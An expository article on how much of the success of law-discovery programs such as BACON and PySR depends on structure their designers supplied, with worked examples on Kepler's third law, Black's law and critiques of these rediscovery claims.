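# Human-Supplied Structure in the Machine Discovery of Physical Laws

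## What a learning system is given before it sees data

The machine discovery of physical laws is a branch of artificial intelligence in which researchers write programs that take in measurements and return equations. It dates from the 1970s. Researchers usually test such programs by rediscovery, giving them data that obey a known law and checking whether they return that law. The standard case is Kepler's third law of planetary motion. According to this law, the square of the time T that a planet takes to orbit the Sun is proportional to the cube of its average distance a from the Sun, with the same constant for every planet. BACON, the first program to make substantial progress on such problems, recovered the law in the late 1970s, and researchers still test newer programs on it.

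Reports of these successes often stress how little the program was given. *Unsupervised Symbolic Anomaly Detection* (2026), for example, states that its system found Kepler's law "without any prior knowledge of the underlying law". The researchers had given the system a table of thirteen planets and dwarf planets, with T and a for each, in units that make T²/a³ close to 1. This raises the question of which part of the work people had done before the program started.

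Kepler began with much less. His raw data, as *Effective Equations in complex systems* (2019) points out in a discussion of BACON, were a list of planetary positions seen from Earth at different times. These positions give directions but not distances, and the planets' periods can't be read directly from them either. Mars returns to the point opposite the Sun about every 780 days, and finding its true period of 687 days requires allowing for the Earth's own motion round the Sun. That motion was still disputed in Kepler's day, when there were three rival planetary systems. *From Kepler to Newton* (2021) mentions at least seventy rounds of checking before he settled on the ellipse. Deciding to compare distance (a) with period (T) was a large part of the discovery, and a program that receives a table of a and T never has to make that decision.

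Supplied structure is everything that designers fix before the system sees data, whether or not they report it. A representation is the set of variables, coordinates and units in which the data reach the system. The table of a and T is one representation of the planets, and a list of dated sky positions would be another. A law is a relation between measurable quantities that holds for a whole class of systems, not only the sample at hand. Kepler's third law, for example, also holds for Neptune, which nobody had identified as a planet when he wrote.

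The hypothesis space is the set of formulas or functions that a system can express and therefore find. A program that can only draw straight lines will miss Kepler's law no matter how many planets it has data on. In *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) pointed out that early learning programs may be unable to describe the right concept, and therefore to learn it, if the designer fixes an unsuitable language.

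Tom Mitchell (1980, quoted in Gordon and desJardins) defined inductive bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. A preference for short formulas is one such bias. Nobody writes down a neural network's bias, so Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, identify it by the functions the network tends to learn from limited data.

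A prior is an inductive bias stated as a weighting over hypotheses before the data come in. *Priors For Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2023) gives the example of sin(sin(x₀ + x₁)) and sin(x₀) + sin(x₁). The two formulas contain the same operations the same number of times, but a physicist would expect the sum of sines to be more likely before seeing any measurements.

### Why some bias is unavoidable

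Suppose a learner must answer a yes/no question about objects with two features, each present or absent. There are four kinds of object, and each can get a yes or a no, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. The learner has seen that an object with neither feature gets a no, and that an object with only one feature gets a yes, whichever feature it is. Two functions fit these observations, "at least one feature" and "exactly one feature", but they give different answers for an object with both.

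Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner which admits every function, and requires only that its answer be consistent with the examples, can repeat what it has seen but has no basis for predicting anything else. It needs a bias to make a prediction about the fourth object, however carefully it studies the three observations.

David Wolpert turned this into a theorem, now called the no-free-lunch theorem. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the simplest exact version. A learner sees the correct yes/no labels for some, but not all, of a finite set of inputs. Its error is the fraction of the unseen inputs that it labels wrongly. The average of this error over all possible labellings of the inputs, weighted equally, is exactly 1/2 for every learning algorithm and every choice of which inputs to reveal.

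In the small example, there are eight ways to label the three observed objects, and each leaves two functions possible. Whatever the learner predicts for the fourth object is right for one of the two and wrong for the other, so over all sixteen functions it is right eight times and wrong eight times. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, concluded that for any two algorithms there are "as many" targets on which the first does better as there are on which the second does. This holds even if one algorithm chooses the methods that best predict held-out data and the other chooses those that predict it worst.

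People often read more into the theorem than it contains. Giving every labelling equal weight amounts to assuming a world in which the past is no guide to anything, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that Wolpert never justified that assumption. They keep a weaker statement that doesn't need it: for any algorithm that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly while another algorithm does well. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, also denies that the theorem recommends equal weighting. He emphasizes a different result, that an algorithm performs well to the extent that it is "aligned" with the problems it is actually used on. The weaker statement is enough for the discovery of laws, but it leaves open which bias to have. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that a single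 preference for simplicity helps a great deal across very different problems.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that a person has chosen, and that any guarantee of their performance is relative to that model. This observation fits the programs in this field well.

### Symbolic regression

This second input is easy to see in symbolic regression. In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of the equation, such as y = kx + b, and the computer finds k and b. In symbolic regression, the computer also searches for the form.

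Symbolic regression treats each candidate formula as an expression tree. *DeSyR* (2026) defines the leaves as variables or constants and the internal nodes as operators from a library that the user prescribes. Kepler's law in the form T = √(a × a × a) is a tree of six nodes: a square root at the top, two multiplications below it and three copies of a. The library determines which formulas the program can consider. Makke and Chawla (2022), in *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression*, show that addition, subtraction, multiplication and the numbers 1 and −1 together generate the polynomials with whole-number coefficients. A program with that library could not write T as a function of a because it could not take a root.

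Many programs search by imitating evolution. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, an open-source tool that starts from a population of random short formulas. PySR draws a dozen, usually picks the one with the best score, copies it with a random change to part of the tree, and replaces the oldest formula with the copy. Occasionally it swaps branches between two good formulas instead. Between rounds it simplifies the algebra and tunes the constants numerically.

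The score cannot be accuracy alone. Infinitely many functions pass through any finite set of points, as Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSR*, note, and a long enough formula will hit every point, noise included. So the programs set accuracy against length. *DeepPySR* (2026) gives the traditional rule:

cost = prediction error + β × number of nodes

The user sets β, and this choice can determine which formula the program selects. Suppose a formula of three nodes has an error of 0.020 and a formula of fifteen nodes has an error of 0.010. With β at 0.001, the penalized errors are 0.023 and 0.025, so the program selects the short formula. With β at 0.0005, they are 0.0215 and 0.0175, so it selects the long one. To avoid relying on a single value of β, many programs return a Pareto front, the list of formulas that no other formula beats on both accuracy and length, and leave the final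 choice to a person.

The length of an expression depends on which operators the library includes, and Bartlett and colleagues call complexity "inherently ambiguous". If someone adds a power operator to the library, Kepler's law shrinks from six nodes to three (a, 1.5 and the power sign), but the law itself is no simpler.

### Six places where human choice enters

For any reported discovery, from BACON to the present, one can look for the human contribution in six places.

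1. Which quantities somebody recorded. For Kepler's third law the usual choice is T and a. The datasets in *AI Descartes* (2021) contain the masses of the two bodies as well, along with their distance and period. Kepler had no such masses. Astronomers ordinarily work out the masses of the Sun and of double stars by applying Newton's version of the very law that the program is to find.

2. The coordinates and units. Measure T in years and a in Earth–Sun distances, and the constant in Kepler's law is 1. Measure them in days and kilometres, and the program must also find a constant of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Take logarithms of both columns and the law becomes a straight line, which the simplest regression will find. Cranmer posed his test problems in the observed units for this reason.

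3. The permitted operations. PySR has no operators of its own. The user lists them, and can define any function of one or two numbers as a new one, which the search then treats on a par with a plus sign.

4. The fitness function, the rule by which the search scores candidates. It includes the measure of error, the penalty for length and the definition of length. Cranmer lets users set the last of these because a function that looks commonplace to a particle physicist may look bizarre to someone who works on fluids, and may be a bad bet there too.

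5. The selection and cleaning of data. Researchers have long coaxed programs into finding textbook laws from "crisp data sets arranged to make the patterns pop out", in the words of Quanta Magazine's *Powerful ‘Machine Scientists’ Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data*. All thirteen bodies in the 2026 table orbit the Sun. Add the moons of Jupiter, and T²/a³ takes a second value about a thousand times larger, because the constant depends on the mass at the centre. Whoever drew up the table knew which bodies belonged together.

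6. The decision that an output counts as the law. In *Unsupervised Symbolic Anomaly Detection* the measure of success was how many of the learned formulas were algebraically equivalent to Kepler's. Cranmer read through each Pareto front by eye and gave credit if the true formula stood anywhere on it. Both are reasonable ways to test software, and neither is open to somebody who does not yet know the law.

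A program given a good table can still fail to find the law. Cranmer ran six programs on the same Kepler data, five times each, with the same judge. PySR recovered the law in all five runs, DSR in four, and the other four programs in none. The variables, units and data were the same for every program, so the vocabulary, the scoring and the search method made the difference between success and failure. Cranmer wrote PySR, and he warns that a package runs more reliably in its author's hands. Some of the failures across his tests were crashes.

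### Generic and answer-specific structure

Supplied structure also varies in how much of the answer it reveals. Assuming smoothness, that nearby inputs produce nearby outputs, helps with most problems in physics but hardly narrows down which law is at work. A preference for short formulas is nearly as general. But if the law to be found is Newton's law of gravity, putting an inverse-square term in the library of candidate terms supplies part of the answer.

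If a program builds formulas from the two masses and the distance r using the four operations of arithmetic, Newton's law without the gravitational constant, m₁ × m₂ ÷ (r × r), takes seven nodes. There are 25,920 trees of that size, though many are the same formula in a different arrangement. If the column for r is replaced with one for 1/r², the law takes five nodes, and there are only 864 trees of that size. This change, which might occupy half a line in a methods section, reduces the number of trees to search by a factor of roughly thirty.

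Many cases fall between generic and specific. Roger Guimerà and Marta Sales-Pardo, whose program Quanta Magazine describes, counted how often each operation occurs in the equations on Wikipedia, so that their program would try a plus sign before a hyperbolic cosine. These counts provide little information about any particular law. Bartlett and colleagues trained their prior on a corpus of well-known scientific equations and had it track which operations occur next to each other. This prior is still generic if the target is a new relation in cosmology, but less so if the target is a textbook law that resembles, or belongs to, the corpus. A useful check is how many other laws the same structure would help to find. Even the inverse-square term is not wholly specific by that standard, since it also applies to the force between electric charges and the brightness of lamps.

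### Ablation

A methods section shows what the designers supplied, but not how much each item mattered. Researchers can test this directly by ablation, which means removing one component, keeping everything else the same, running the system again and measuring what it can still do. If the system still finds the law, it did not need that component for that result; otherwise, its earlier success depended on it.

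Makke and Chawla report a small experiment that works as an ablation, although they do not present it as one. They sampled twenty points from each of several known functions and fitted the points with a weighted sum of library terms. When the library held only the powers of x from 1 to 9, the method recovered all six polynomials exactly. When they added sine, cosine, tangent, the exponential and the sigmoid (an S-shaped curve), it recovered none of them, and for x + x² + x⁴ + x⁵ its predictions were slightly worse than always guessing the average. Several of the functions look alike over the short range sampled, and the method did not penalize using too many of them. A method that penalized longer expressions might well have succeeded. Still, the designer had helped by leaving the extra functions out of the first library. Much supplied structure consists of exclusions like this, and ablating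 them means restoring the excluded options.

The same experiments show why an ablation should check the formula as well as the fit. When the target was sin(x²)cos(x) − 1 and the method had only powers of x to work with, it returned a polynomial that accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the test points. The restriction barely reduced the accuracy of its predictions, but the method did not find the law.

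Removing components one at a time can also mislead, because one may compensate for the loss of another. A program that cannot fit constants will still find Kepler's third law if the units make the constant 1, and a program that can fit constants will find it in days and kilometres. Each component therefore looks dispensable when removed alone, but the program cannot find the law when both are removed. Some components, such as the choice of variables, cannot be deleted because the program needs some input. These can be tested by substituting a cruder version, such as dated positions in the sky instead of a and T for Kepler's third law.

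Such tests are less common than claims of autonomy. Zhang and colleagues call AutoSR fully automated, and it recovered all nine equations they selected for it. Its input includes the meanings of the variables, the criterion for judging answers and any requirements an acceptable equation should meet. The researchers leave component ablations to future work, so it is not yet known how much the search and the specification each contributed to the nine successes.

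## BACON and Kepler's third law

BACON is a series of programs that Pat Langley began in the 1970s and developed at Carnegie Mellon University with Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow. They named it after Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who wanted science to work up from observations to general laws. Langley (1977) introduced the first program in *BACON*, and the numbered versions run from BACON.1 to BACON.6.

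The group wanted a theory of human discovery as well as a useful tool. Simon had long held that creative thinking is ordinary problem solving, a search through possibilities guided by rules of thumb, and a program that found real laws this way would be evidence for that view. Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983), in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, concluded that such a program can make major discoveries from data, "unaided by theoretical concepts", and they called Kepler's third law "a product of pure Baconian induction". They also mention debugging early versions mainly on data for Kepler's third law, Ohm's law of electric current and Snell's law of refraction, so BACON's best-known success was on a problem its designers had used while building it.

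### Three rules and three planets

Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, give the rules that BACON applies to two columns of numbers, X and Y:

- If X rises as Y rises, compute the ratio X/Y.
- If X rises as Y falls, compute the product XY.
- If a column is nearly constant, propose as a law that it always has that value.

The program treats each new ratio or product like measured data and applies the same rules to it. For Kepler's third law, BACON.1 received data on three invented planets, with distances D of 1, 4 and 9 and periods P of 1, 8 and 27.

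| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so the program computes D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies these two terms and gets D³/P², which is 1 for all three planets. The third rule then applies, and the program returns D³/P² = 1.

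The designers said that they had contrived these numbers to fit the law exactly, but the rules also work on real planets. In *Bivariate Scientific Function Finding in a Sampled, Real-Data Testbed*, Schaffer (1993) traces the same three steps on modern figures for Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars and Jupiter. With distances in millions of miles and periods in days, D³/P² is between 6.024 and 6.035 for all five.

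The user defines "nearly constant" by setting a tolerance, the largest percentage by which any value may differ from the average. This number can determine which law the program returns. For example, if planets at the same three distances had periods that grew as D to the power 1.4 instead of 1.5, the rules would lead through the same columns, and D³/P² would come out at 1, 1.32 and 1.55, all within 23 per cent of their average. With a tolerance of 30 per cent, the program would stop there and return Kepler's law, which is false for these planets. With a tolerance of 15 per cent, it would continue towards the correct answer, D⁷/P⁵. BACON's designers used both tolerances on real data. Because the rules build small whole-number powers first, a loose tolerance strongly favours laws with such powers.

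### A rival law for the same planets

Albrecht Heeffer, of Ghent University, found another formula that fits the three invented planets. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, gives it as

P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 3/5

One quadratic equation gives periods of exactly 1, 8 and 27 at distances of 1, 4 and 9. At a distance of 16 it gives 69, where Kepler's law gives 64. Heeffer asks why BACON.1 did not return this quadratic, which he considers simpler than Kepler's law, and answers that the program's designers set up its rules to find Kepler's law.

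The quadratic's fit is somewhat less impressive than the comparison suggests, because the quadratic has three adjustable numbers and there are three planets, so some quadratic would have fitted whatever the periods had been. Kepler's formula has one adjustable number, so its fit is better evidence. But BACON.1 never considered the quadratic, so it did not reject it for this reason. Miller and Banerjee, who rebuilt the program at the University of Cambridge, explain in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data* (2025) that BACON cannot handle a relation that is a sum of three different terms. It can multiply and divide columns and check whether one column is a straight-line function of another, so the quadratic is not among the formulas it can find.

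More data would help, up to a point. A fourth planet with D = 16 and P = 64 eliminates Heeffer's formula, but subtracting (D − 1)(D − 4)(D − 9)/252 from that formula produces a new one that fits all four planets. At a distance of 25, the new formula gives 117.4 instead of the correct 125. A fifth planet would eliminate it, but a similar correction would produce another wrong formula that fits, however many planets are added. BACON.1's permitted operations determined which of the fitting formulas it found.

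Later versions permitted different operations. *The Search for Regularity* (Langley, Zytkow and colleagues, 1984) describes how the user of BACON.6 specifies which forms of law to consider, such as y = ax² + bx + c or sin(y) = ax + b. The program first tries values of 1, 0 and −1 for the unknown coefficients, keeps the few combinations that correlate best with the data, and adjusts them by 0.5, then 0.25 and so on until nothing improves. If BACON.6 were given the data for the three planets and only the quadratic form, with P as y, its hypothesis space would include Heeffer's formula but not Kepler's law.

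BACON.1's rules were useful for more than Kepler's third law. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* (Langley, 1979) lists versions of the ideal gas law, Coulomb's law, Ohm's law and Galileo's laws for the pendulum and for constant acceleration among the successes of a program built on the same few heuristics. Multiplying and dividing is useful for a large family of laws. Heeffer is right that the rules selected the answer, but it is more accurate to say that they were set up to find power laws than to find Kepler's third law.

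### Several variables

Many laws relate more than two quantities, and from BACON.3 onwards the program could deal with them by holding all but one fixed. The ideal gas law is a good example. It relates the pressure p, volume V, temperature T and amount N of a gas. Langley and colleagues gave BACON.6 three values for each of p, T and N, which makes 27 combinations, and a value of V for each. BACON.3 climbs the same levels with the simpler rules:

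1. Hold N at 1 and T at 10 degrees Celsius, and vary the pressure. Volume falls as pressure rises, so the program computes pV, which is about 2,355 every time.
2. Repeat at 20 and 30 degrees. The constant becomes about 2,438 and then 2,521. The program now treats these constants as data and finds a straight line, pV = 8.32T + 2,271.
3. Repeat with N at 2 and 3. The slope goes from 8.32 to 16.64 to 24.96, and the intercept doubles and triples with it. Both are proportional to N, so pV = 8.32N(T + 273).

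The table gave temperatures in Celsius. In the last line, the program added 273 to them, in effect changing to the Kelvin scale, on which the law takes its simplest form. The designers had not put this small change of representation into the table.

The procedure, however, requires that somebody has already picked the relevant quantities and can set each one to any value while holding the others fixed. Schaffer, who read through twenty years of the journal *Physical Review* for his tests, found that physicists hardly ever reported data collected this way. Measurements were expensive, the most informative ones were often technically impossible, and some researchers could only observe.

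The order in which the program takes up the variables can also matter. Miller and Banerjee show this with Black's law, which gives the final temperature when two bodies of different temperature come into contact. If the program begins by varying one of the initial temperatures, each step leads to a constant or a straight line. If it begins with one of the masses, the first step requires a sum of three terms and the search fails. A person who lists the variables in a helpful order therefore gives the program help that is not visible in the finished equation. Zytkow's successor program FAHRENHEIT could try different orders itself.

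### Inventing specific heat

Black's law also contains a quantity that nobody had measured when Joseph Black worked on it around 1760. Mix equal masses of water at 0 degrees and mercury at 100 degrees, and the mixture settles at only about 3 degrees, because mercury takes far less heat to warm than water does. Black assigned each substance a number, its specific heat. With c for specific heat, M for mass, T₁ and T₂ for the initial temperatures and T for the final one, the law is

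(c₁M₁ + c₂M₂)T = c₁M₁T₁ + c₂M₂T₂

An experimenter can tell BACON that a beaker contains mercury, but "mercury" is a name and the program can't multiply by it. From BACON.4 onwards, the program could create a number for the name, which its designers called an intrinsic property. As Langley and Zytkow explain, the program first finds the law for water mixed with water. When it replaces the second substance with mercury or alcohol, one coefficient in the law changes, and the program stores each value as a property of the second substance. At this stage the property is circular, since it repeats the measurement that produced it. The program then makes mercury the first substance and repeats the experiment with all three as the second. The new coefficients turn out to be proportional to the stored ones. This was not guaranteed, so the property can now be used to make real predictions. Relative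 to water at 1, the program's values are 0.0332 for mercury and 0.456 for alcohol.

Introducing specific heat was the most impressive thing BACON did, because specific heat was not a column in the table. The designers had still supplied the idea that substances might differ by one hidden number each, and the experiments that isolated it. They supplied more in chemistry, where they gave BACON.6 a routine that checks every newly created property for a common divisor. For three compounds, the program obtained 1.14, 0.57 and 2.28 as the weights of oxygen that combine with a fixed weight of nitrogen. The routine found the common divisor 0.57 and replaced the weights with 2, 1 and 4. Under John Dalton's law of multiple proportions, these ratios are small whole numbers, so the designers had nearly built the law into the routine.

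Langley, Bradshaw and Simon (1981) added an assumption of symmetry in *BACON.5*. If two bodies have the same kinds of properties, the program works out how the result depends on one of them and then tries the same form for the other. Bradshaw and colleagues say that this saves a great deal of search but that other versions found Black's law without it. However, they admit in a footnote to the same paper that BACON.4's published derivation was incomplete and that BACON.5's was correct, so the comparison is not good evidence that BACON can find the law without assuming symmetry.

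The same paper describes a version of the program, not yet built, that would be given more structure. It would know in advance that heat is a quantity that adds up and that mixing conserves it, and that temperature is heat divided by capacity for heat. The form of Black's law would then follow by algebra, and the data would be needed only to show that substances differ and by how much. The paper says that "inductive search is essentially eliminated", and that the law becomes so obvious that one wonders why clever people had missed it for thirty years. This gives a rough way to measure supplied structure, by how much search remains after somebody has supplied it.

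### What Kepler and his contemporaries had

Heeffer's main complaint is historical. The BACON group said that in some cases the program had essentially the same data as the discoverers, and Heeffer checked this against the historical sources.

The distances BACON.3 used to find Kepler's third law were close to Kepler's own. In units of the Earth's distance from the Sun, it had 5.199 for Jupiter and 9.539 for Saturn, and Kepler in 1618 had 5.200 and 9.510. The other column of data was stranger, because instead of periods it gave the angle between the planet and a fixed star at various times, as seen from the Sun. BACON.3 plotted this angle against time and took the slope s, which is 0.986 degrees per day for the Earth and 4.091 for Mercury. Since s is 360 divided by the period in days, the program's result, that D³s² is always about 0.971 when D is the distance, is Kepler's third law in other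 units.

Astronomers have to calculate these readings, like the periods, from positions seen from the Earth, because no one has taken them from the Sun. This is true even though the readings look closer to raw observation than the periods do. Heeffer reports that no such table appears in *Harmonices Mundi*, the book in which Kepler published the law.

Snell's law is a worse case. It states that when light passes from one medium into another, the sine of the angle of incidence divided by the sine of the angle of refraction is constant. BACON.4 received a table of sines. Its designers explain in a note that the program had no rule for taking sines, so they "simply told the system to examine the sines". BACON.5 instead received the lengths of the opposite side and hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle, whose ratio is the sine. The table of sines, as Heeffer reproduces it, can't have come from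 an experiment. It describes light entering water and oil from a vacuum, which nobody could arrange in the early seventeenth century, and it inverts the ratio. Three of its sines are greater than 1, which is impossible for any real angle.

Heeffer points out that an early version of BACON.5, which contained a routine for fitting polynomials, should have returned the wrong law of refraction from the historical data. The standard figures came from Ptolemy in the second century. For light going from air into water at angles of 10, 20, 30 degrees and so on up to 80, he gave refracted angles of 8, 15.5, 22.5, 29, 35, 40.5, 45.5 and 50 degrees. The steps between them shrink by exactly half a degree each time, so a quadratic fits the table perfectly and the sine law doesn't. At 80 degrees, the sine law gives between 47 and 48 degrees, while Ptolemy's table has 50. Heeffer attributes the regularity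 to an ancient practice of building tables from steadily shrinking steps.

Kepler, working from a later copy of the table by the medieval scholar Witelo, noticed that the steps changed too evenly and concluded that Witelo had adjusted his measurements to make them orderly. None of BACON's rules could lead to that conclusion, because they treat an exact pattern in the numbers as the thing to be found.

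Heeffer thinks that Kepler worked in the opposite direction from BACON, starting with a mathematical relation and then checking it against observations. The evidence for this is good in the case of refraction. Kepler drew a diagram of the light rays and tested eleven ratios of lengths in it, rejecting all of them, though the diagram also contained the right ratio. There is much less evidence about how he found the third law. Kepler recorded that the idea came to him on 8 March 1618, that he rejected it after a mistaken calculation, and that he returned to it on 15 May, but he did not say where it came from. Heeffer admits this and still says "we may safely state" that induction from data played no part, which is more than the record supports. The record also does not support the claim by Bradshaw and colleagues that Kepler found the law by pure induction.

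### Tests on data that nobody had chosen for BACON

Through the 1980s, researchers demonstrated BACON and its successors on a handful of famous laws. Cullen Schaffer wanted to know how often the method would work on ordinary physics. After finalizing his programs and their tolerances, he collected 100 cases from early twentieth-century issues of *Physical Review* in which a physicist had published a table of two quantities and proposed a formula. He then counted how often a program returned the same form of equation as the physicist and how often it returned a different one.

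His description of the earlier demonstrations explains why he took this precaution. BACON's designers had used a different tolerance for each of three sets of real data, each just loose enough for the program to find the historical law. For Ohm's data the tolerance had to be at least 14 per cent, a number that someone who does not know the law has no way to choose.

| Program | Same form as the physicist | Different form |
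|---|---|---|
| BACON's method, tolerance 30% | 33.0 | 31.3 |
| BACON's method, tolerance 7.5% | 17.8 | 13.8 |
| BACON's method, tolerance 1.875% | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Power laws and straight lines only, tolerance 30% | 28.0 | 24.8 |
| E* | 31.5 | 10.2 |

The figures are out of 100, with fractions because some cases contained several tables. In the remaining cases the program proposed nothing. BACON's method matched the physicist's formula in up to a third of cases without using any knowledge of the subject, and Schaffer counts this as evidence against the view that discovery from data alone is impossible. But it produced about one false lead for every success, and a stricter tolerance barely improved the ratio. Its more elaborate formulas were particularly unreliable. At a tolerance of 15 per cent, they matched the physicist's in fewer than one case and differed in more than nine.

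Schaffer then removed the search. His program E tries six fixed relations, in which y is proportional to x raised to the power ½, 1, 2, −½, −1 or −2, and reports the best one if the ratio of y to that power of x is constant to within 10 per cent. On 75 of the cases, E agreed with the physicist 13 times and disagreed 9.4 times. At the same tolerance, the restricted version of BACON's method, which tries only power laws and straight lines, agreed 10.4 times and disagreed 8.1 times. The rules for building new terms, which BACON's designers had presented as central to the program, added nothing on these cases. Physicists mostly proposed a few simple forms, and the hard part was judging when to believe one of them.

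E could not have found Kepler's third law, because the power 3/2 is not on its list. Building terms step by step therefore matters for the law that made BACON famous, but it seems to matter rarely in everyday physics, at least in the two-variable problems that Schaffer tested.

Schaffer's last program, E*, focused on judging candidate formulas. It checks how far the best formula is ahead of its nearest competitors, and whether the errors left over after fitting a straight line follow a pattern. In one case the points look perfectly straight, but the leftover errors form a clear curve, and the physicist had proposed something more complicated than a line. E* found about as many of the physicists' formulas as BACON's method at its loosest settings, with a third as many false leads. It also relied on human-supplied structure, because Schaffer had developed its criteria using 117 earlier cases,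 which were real examples of what physicists accept. It still failed on two thirds of the simplest problems in the field.

### The Cambridge rebuild

Miller and Banerjee's new version, BACON.7, keeps the basic rules of BACON.1 and adds better ways of handling noise. For example, when different parts of the data yield different relations, it can choose the most common one, and it averages the results before moving to the next variable. Miller and Banerjee compared BACON.7 with Cranmer's PySR, which they call a neural-network method although it is an evolutionary search.

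BACON.7 recovered the correct forms of the ideal gas law and an extended version of Ohm's law from 27 synthetic data points each, with up to 4 per cent noise. It also predicted the noise-free values better than PySR, which missed the form of Ohm's law whenever there was noise. PySR did better on Black's law, which it found at every noise level, while BACON.7 failed from 2 per cent upwards. With noisy data, the original BACON methods, as rebuilt for the same study, succeeded only on the ideal gas law at 0.5 per cent.

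These results depend on how Miller and Banerjee define success. Following Langley, they say that BACON can find a law if at least one combination of its settings leads to it. The settings include tolerances for a constant and for a straight line, and a threshold for ignoring an intercept. They report finding working combinations "after much trial and error", and they saved a separate settings file for each law and noise level.

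One of their examples depended on knowing the answer. For Ohm's law, the program should first find a relation between the current I and the product IL, where L is the length of the wire. On noisy data it kept proposing a relation between I and L instead, until they raised the intercept threshold to 3. They knew to reject that relation because they knew Ohm's law. A scientist with a new set of measurements would have had several formulas from several settings and no reason to prefer the right one.

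They gave PySR credit if the correct form appeared anywhere in its list of results, which is generous too, but they did not adjust it in the same way because, they write, they did not know which settings to change. The data also suited BACON.7 because they formed a complete grid of three values per variable, which its averaging needs. In a further test on a formula from probability theory, they gave their version of BACON.6 the correct form with only the coefficients missing, while PySR had to find the form as well. BACON.6 recovered the coefficients almost exactly, but with half a per cent of noise, its leading coefficient fell from 1.252 to 0.968 and the constant term changed from −0.326 to 1.307. The rebuild shows that simple rules can beat a much more powerful search on small, tidy data sets, but not how either program would do if nobody knew the law.

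### The hindsight objection

Around 1990, Yulin Qin and Herbert Simon gave 14 people BACON's version of Kepler's problem, an experiment they describe in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*. The participants received the planets' distances and periods as plain numbers, without being told what the numbers measured. Four found the law, and a fifth came very close. They searched mostly among possible formulas, using rules of thumb that resembled BACON's. Qin and Simon took this as support for BACON as a model of how people discover things.

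David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter drew the opposite lesson from the experiment. In *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992), they criticized AI programs that start from representations prepared by people, and BACON was one of their main examples. Their argument about Kepler's third law runs roughly like this:

1. BACON received the planets' average distances and periods and nothing else, and these are exactly the quantities in the law.
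2. Kepler had far more in front of him, most of it irrelevant or misleading, including his own theory that the five regular solids determine the spacing of the planets. He had to work out which quantities mattered.
3. BACON also received its idea of what a law looks like, namely an algebraic formula of the kind that physicists now consider normal. Few people in Kepler's day expected that.
4. The programmers could prepare the problem in this way only because they already knew the solution.

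They concluded that BACON succeeded almost entirely because of the preparation, and that the program had skipped the part of the work that took Kepler years. They argued that if students can solve the prepared problem in about an hour, it can't be the problem Kepler faced.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. BACON.3's angles are a partial exception to the first, but they too presuppose a Sun-centred system. The third is only partly right. According to Heeffer's account of the refraction work, Kepler was testing ratios of lengths, and of their squares and cubes, fifteen years before he published the third law. His search, like the program's, favoured simple powers and proportions. The fourth premise is true of the choice of columns and of the tolerances that Schaffer describes. It is less convincing for the rules, because multiplying and dividing columns helps with many other laws.

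BACON's designers had conceded much of this before 1992. Langley and colleagues wrote in 1984 that "the relevant variables are provided by the programmer", and that they wanted to understand how discoveries could have been made rather than explain the historical details. They hoped to build other programs whose output would serve as BACON's input. Bradshaw and colleagues listed gathering data and inventing instruments as parts of science that BACON left out. Langley and Zytkow defended the series in 1988 as "sufficient models", which have roughly the same abilities as a scientist without following the same steps, and they acknowledged that Ohm, Coulomb and Black had worked differently. Bridewell (2010), in *Two Kinds of Knowledge in Scientific Discovery*, argued that the programs had disproved a widespread belief that discovery needs a "divine spark".

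This defence supports a limited claim. Deriving a formula from a good table is a real part of science. Ten of Qin and Simon's fourteen participants failed to derive Kepler's law this way, and BACON does it by explicit rules. The defence does not support the stronger claim, made in 1983, that the program reached such laws without theoretical concepts, because a planet's distance from the Sun is a theoretical concept and was a controversial one in 1600.

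Kenneth Forbus, Dedre Gentner and colleagues replied to Chalmers, French and Hofstadter in 1998, in *Analogy Just Looks Like High Level Perception*. They were defending not BACON but their own program for finding analogies, which the 1992 paper had also attacked. They argued that researchers can reasonably study how representations are compared separately from how they are built, and connect the two later. They also pointed out that Copycat, a program by Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell that the critics held up as a better approach, works only in a small world of letter strings, with concepts that its designers chose and coded by hand. The first point applies equally well to BACON, as long as nobody presents the part studied separately as the whole. The second shows that the critics' preferred approach has the same problem, because although Copycat builds its own description of each puzzle,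 it uses a vocabulary that people gave it.

### AM and the language of mathematics

Douglas Lenat reached a similar diagnosis about his own program, AM, which he wrote in the mid-1970s to explore elementary mathematics. According to Langley and Zytkow, AM began with about 100 basic concepts, such as sets, lists and equality, and generated new ones by generalizing, specializing and combining them. It arrived at natural numbers, multiplication and prime numbers, and at the conjecture that every number has a unique factorization into primes.

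AM represented its concepts as short Lisp programs and produced new ones by making small changes to the code. For example, its test for whether two lists are equal compares their first elements and then applies the same test to the rest. Without the comparison of first elements, the function tests only whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of number.

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, was meant to discover new heuristics as well as new concepts. It became known for designing the fleets with which Lenat won a national tournament of a space-battle game in 1981 and again in 1982. Lenat regularly checked its results and removed the bad ones. He credited about 60 per cent of the first win to himself and 40 per cent to Eurisko, an estimate of a kind that few designers in this field have given.

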